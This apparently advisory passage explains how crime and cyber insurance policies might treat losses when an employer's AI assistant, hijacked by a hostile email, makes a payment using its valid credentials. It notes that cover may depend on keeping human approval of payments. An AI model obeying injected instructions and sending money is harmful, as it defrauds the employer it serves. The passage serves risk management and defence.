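Insurance may cover part of the loss from an injection, but the employer should check how its policies would treat one. A crime policy might cover a payment made by a deceived employee without making clear whether it covers one made by a deceived AI assistant. A cyber policy might cover only losses from unauthorised access, whereas a hijacked assistant uses valid credentials and permissions that the employer granted. Either policy might exclude losses caused by AI. The employer can describe the hostile-email case to its insurer and ask for a written answer on each point. It should also ask whether cover depends on a particular control, because an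 employer that promised human approval of every payment could lose its cover by switching to automatic approval.
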